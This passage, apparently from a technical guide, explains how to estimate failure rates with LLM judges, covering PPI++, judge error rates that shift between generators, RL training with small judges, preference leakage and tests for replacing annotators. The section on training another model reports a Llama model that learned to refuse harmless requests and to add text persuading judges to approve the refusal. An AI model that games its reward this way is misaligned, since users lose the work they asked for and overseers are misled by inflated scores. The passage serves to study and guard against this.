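| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda = 1$ | ±5.1 points |
| PPI++, $\lambda = 0.57$ | ±4.2 points |

With human labels alone, a margin of 4.2 points would take about 345 labels. PPI++ is also safer with a poor judge, because $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the one from human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared these methods and also found PPI++ more efficient than the correction.

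However, prediction-powered inference needs labels from the outputs the team is measuring. If 20% of an old labelled sample was unfaithful and 40% of the new summaries are, the version with $\lambda = 1$ gives 35%, even if the judge's error rates haven't changed. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 40%, so a team can use it with old labels as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

### How a new generator can reverse a ranking

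Error rates often change with the generator. Suppose a new summariser makes subtler mistakes, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60 while its specificity stays at 0.85. If 30% of the new summaries are unfaithful, the judge flags 28.5%. The correction with the old error rates turns this into 18%, so the new summariser looks better than the old one at 20%, although it is much worse. In general, the error in the corrected rate is

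$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta\text{sensitivity} - (1-\theta)\,\Delta\text{specificity}}{\text{old sensitivity} + \text{old specificity} - 1}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the new value minus the old one. The division makes the problem worse for weak judges.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged yes or no whether each model's reasoning led to the correct answer. The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and it caught fewer than half of either model's wrong answers. The table gives estimates of each model's accuracy.

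| Method | Gemma | Qwen | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Share that the judge passed | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected, using Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, using each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

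Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts put Qwen clearly ahead, and correcting both models with Qwen's error rates more than doubled the error in the estimated difference between them. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly with the same number of labels as the shared correction, but overestimated Gemma's lead. Because the judge was so weak, PPI++ relied mostly on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma had probably done better than on the rest.

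Comparing the judge's error rates for the two models would have exposed the problem in biology but not in mathematics. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the differences in the judge's error rates were small enough that they could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Mistral Large is far bigger than the judges a team would run locally, and the held-out experiments showed that fine-tuned small judges also lose accuracy on newer generators.

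### Training another model with a judge

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge scores some answers too highly, the model can therefore learn to write more like them.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this with small judges that gave scores from 0 to 9. The researchers treated OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. They used it to score about 164,000 responses and fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to match its scores. Some judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning.

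When the 14-billion-parameter judge answered without reasoning, fine-tuning raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from an alpha of 0.42 to 0.88 on a fixed test of 738 responses. Before fine-tuning, most of the models scored better when they reasoned, but afterwards the difference was small. For judges that compared pairs, fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 10 points with or without reasoning, so they were still about 5 points more accurate when they reasoned.

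The researchers then used the judges to train three other models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals during training, gpt-oss-120b scored the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The table compares each judge's agreement on the fixed test with how those scores changed.

| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Scores from gpt-oss-120b during training |
|---|---|---|
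| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a marking guide for each prompt | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 0.86 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, trained on brief reasoning | 0.80 | Fell more than with medium-length reasoning |
| 8B, trained on medium-length reasoning | 0.86 | Mixed, better than with brief reasoning |
| 4B, trained on long reasoning | 0.86 | Rose to a high level |
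| 8B, trained on long reasoning | 0.89 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement on the fixed test predicted the outcome poorly. The judge with the highest agreement, 0.90, failed, while a much smaller one with 0.86 appeared to succeed. One likely reason is that the fixed test contained ordinary responses, whereas training pushes a model towards unusual responses that the judge overrates. In every case, the judge used for training gave its model steadily higher scores, so its scores would not have warned the team of a failure. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the fall.

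A Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored well but had stopped doing the tasks. When the researchers read 100 of its outputs, they found that it refused harmless requests and added text that persuaded judges to approve the refusal. Its scores from gpt-oss-120b stayed high even after the researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to guard against the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1 in a public benchmark, where the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 90% of creative writing prompts.

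A second judge from another company is therefore not a sufficient safeguard. People need to read samples of the outputs throughout training, especially when scores jump, as they did in this experiment after 700 to 1,000 steps. The study didn't test yes/no verdicts, but training a model on a yes/no judge's log-odds would likewise reward outputs that the judge wrongly passes.

### Errors and preferences inherited from a teacher

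The reasoning judges imitated their teacher, gpt-oss-120b, closely enough that a trick that worked on them also worked on it. The judges trained without its reasoning had weaknesses too, but the methods models used to exploit them did not work on gpt-oss-120b. A judge that imitates its teacher more closely probably shares more of its weaknesses.

Testing a judge against its teacher's labels can miss such blind spots completely. Suppose a teacher misses every wrong date, and 30 of the 150 unfaithful summaries have no other fault. A small judge that copies the teacher perfectly would score 100% against the teacher's labels but have a sensitivity of at most 80% against correct ones. Using the teacher's labels to correct a failure rate would give the share of outputs that the teacher would reject, not the share that are bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a judge trained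 by one teacher inherits its biases, such as a preference for long responses, and recommends checking the judge against independent human labels.

A judge can also favour other models that learned from its teacher or from the judge itself. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged pairs of answers from these students. The researchers compared the win rate each judge gave its own student with the average of the win rates that judge and another judge gave the same student, and expressed the excess as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gave its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gave the same student 40%, the average would be 50%, and GPT-4o's rate would exceed it by 10 points, or 20% of the average.

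With Mistral-7B students, the excess averaged 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but it was about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Both high figures involve Gemini, so its preferences may account for much of the effect. The excess also depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Average excess |
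|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had been trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

The smallest students benefited most, perhaps because they mainly learned the teacher's style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified the right student 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the excess for GPT and Gemini. The effect was weakest on mathematics questions and stronger on writing.

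These scores don't show which judge was right. In a separate test with human labels, Li and colleagues counted how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a model trained on GPT outputs, and subtracted how often it wrongly preferred the other model. The difference was 17.8 points. Asking the judge to reason lowered it only to 15.6, while calibration on a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3. All these results come from pairwise choices. A yes/no judge with the same preference would be too lenient towards related generators, which is another reason its error rates can vary between generators.

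Some teams avoid related judges. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes a panel of three judges from different companies, none from the teacher's or student's model family. The judges checked outputs against the original article, never against the teacher's answer. Related models may have inherited the same way of deciding, as *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out, so agreement between them is weaker evidence.

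### Fresh labels and tests for replacing annotators

The most direct safeguard is to have people label a fresh random sample of outputs, preferably one per source. The same sample can be used to estimate the failure rate with PPI++ and to check whether the judge's error rates have changed. The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, because seeing them tends to make labellers agree with the judge. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdicts.

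A team needs a new sample whenever it changes generator. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each generator, with intervals, before using the same correction for the old and new generators. But small samples can miss important changes. With 40 bad outputs from the old generator and 60 from the new one, a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.60 would be obvious, but a fall to 0.80 could easily look like chance. If 30% of the new outputs were bad, that smaller fall would lower the corrected rate by 4 percentage points.

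A team may also want to know whether a judge can replace some of its annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, measure how well that person and the judge each agree with the remaining annotators.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
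3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge does better than one annotator on 8 of 100 summaries, worse on 14 and equally well on 78. The judge then does at least as well as the annotator on 86% of the summaries, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 92%. The judge wins with an allowance of 0.2 but not with 0.1, so it can pass while agreeing with the other annotators less often than the annotator it replaces.

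Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which included model outputs, human-written text and images. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. Small models did worse. With instructions alone, Llama 3.1 passed on three of the eight datasets it could process, and Mistral 7B passed on one.

Their test requires annotators to label many of the same items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label and measures how agreement changes. The judge passes if the replacement is unlikely to increase disagreement by more than 10%. About 100 items were often enough, though yes/no labels need more.

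Omar and colleagues tried up to five ways of prompting each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, Gemma 3 12B on 8 of 17, Qwen3-8B on 4 of 12 and Llama 3.1 8B on 2 of 12. All of these counts are somewhat generous because the best prompt was chosen on the same items it was tested on. The researchers advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because even random labels can pass when people hardly agree.

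A judge that passes either test can still give a biased failure rate. If most of its mistakes are false alarms, the share of outputs it flags will be too high, even if it makes no more mistakes than a person, and judging more outputs won't fix this. A team that replaces annotators with a judge therefore still needs some human labels to correct the rate, and it should repeat the test when the generator changes.
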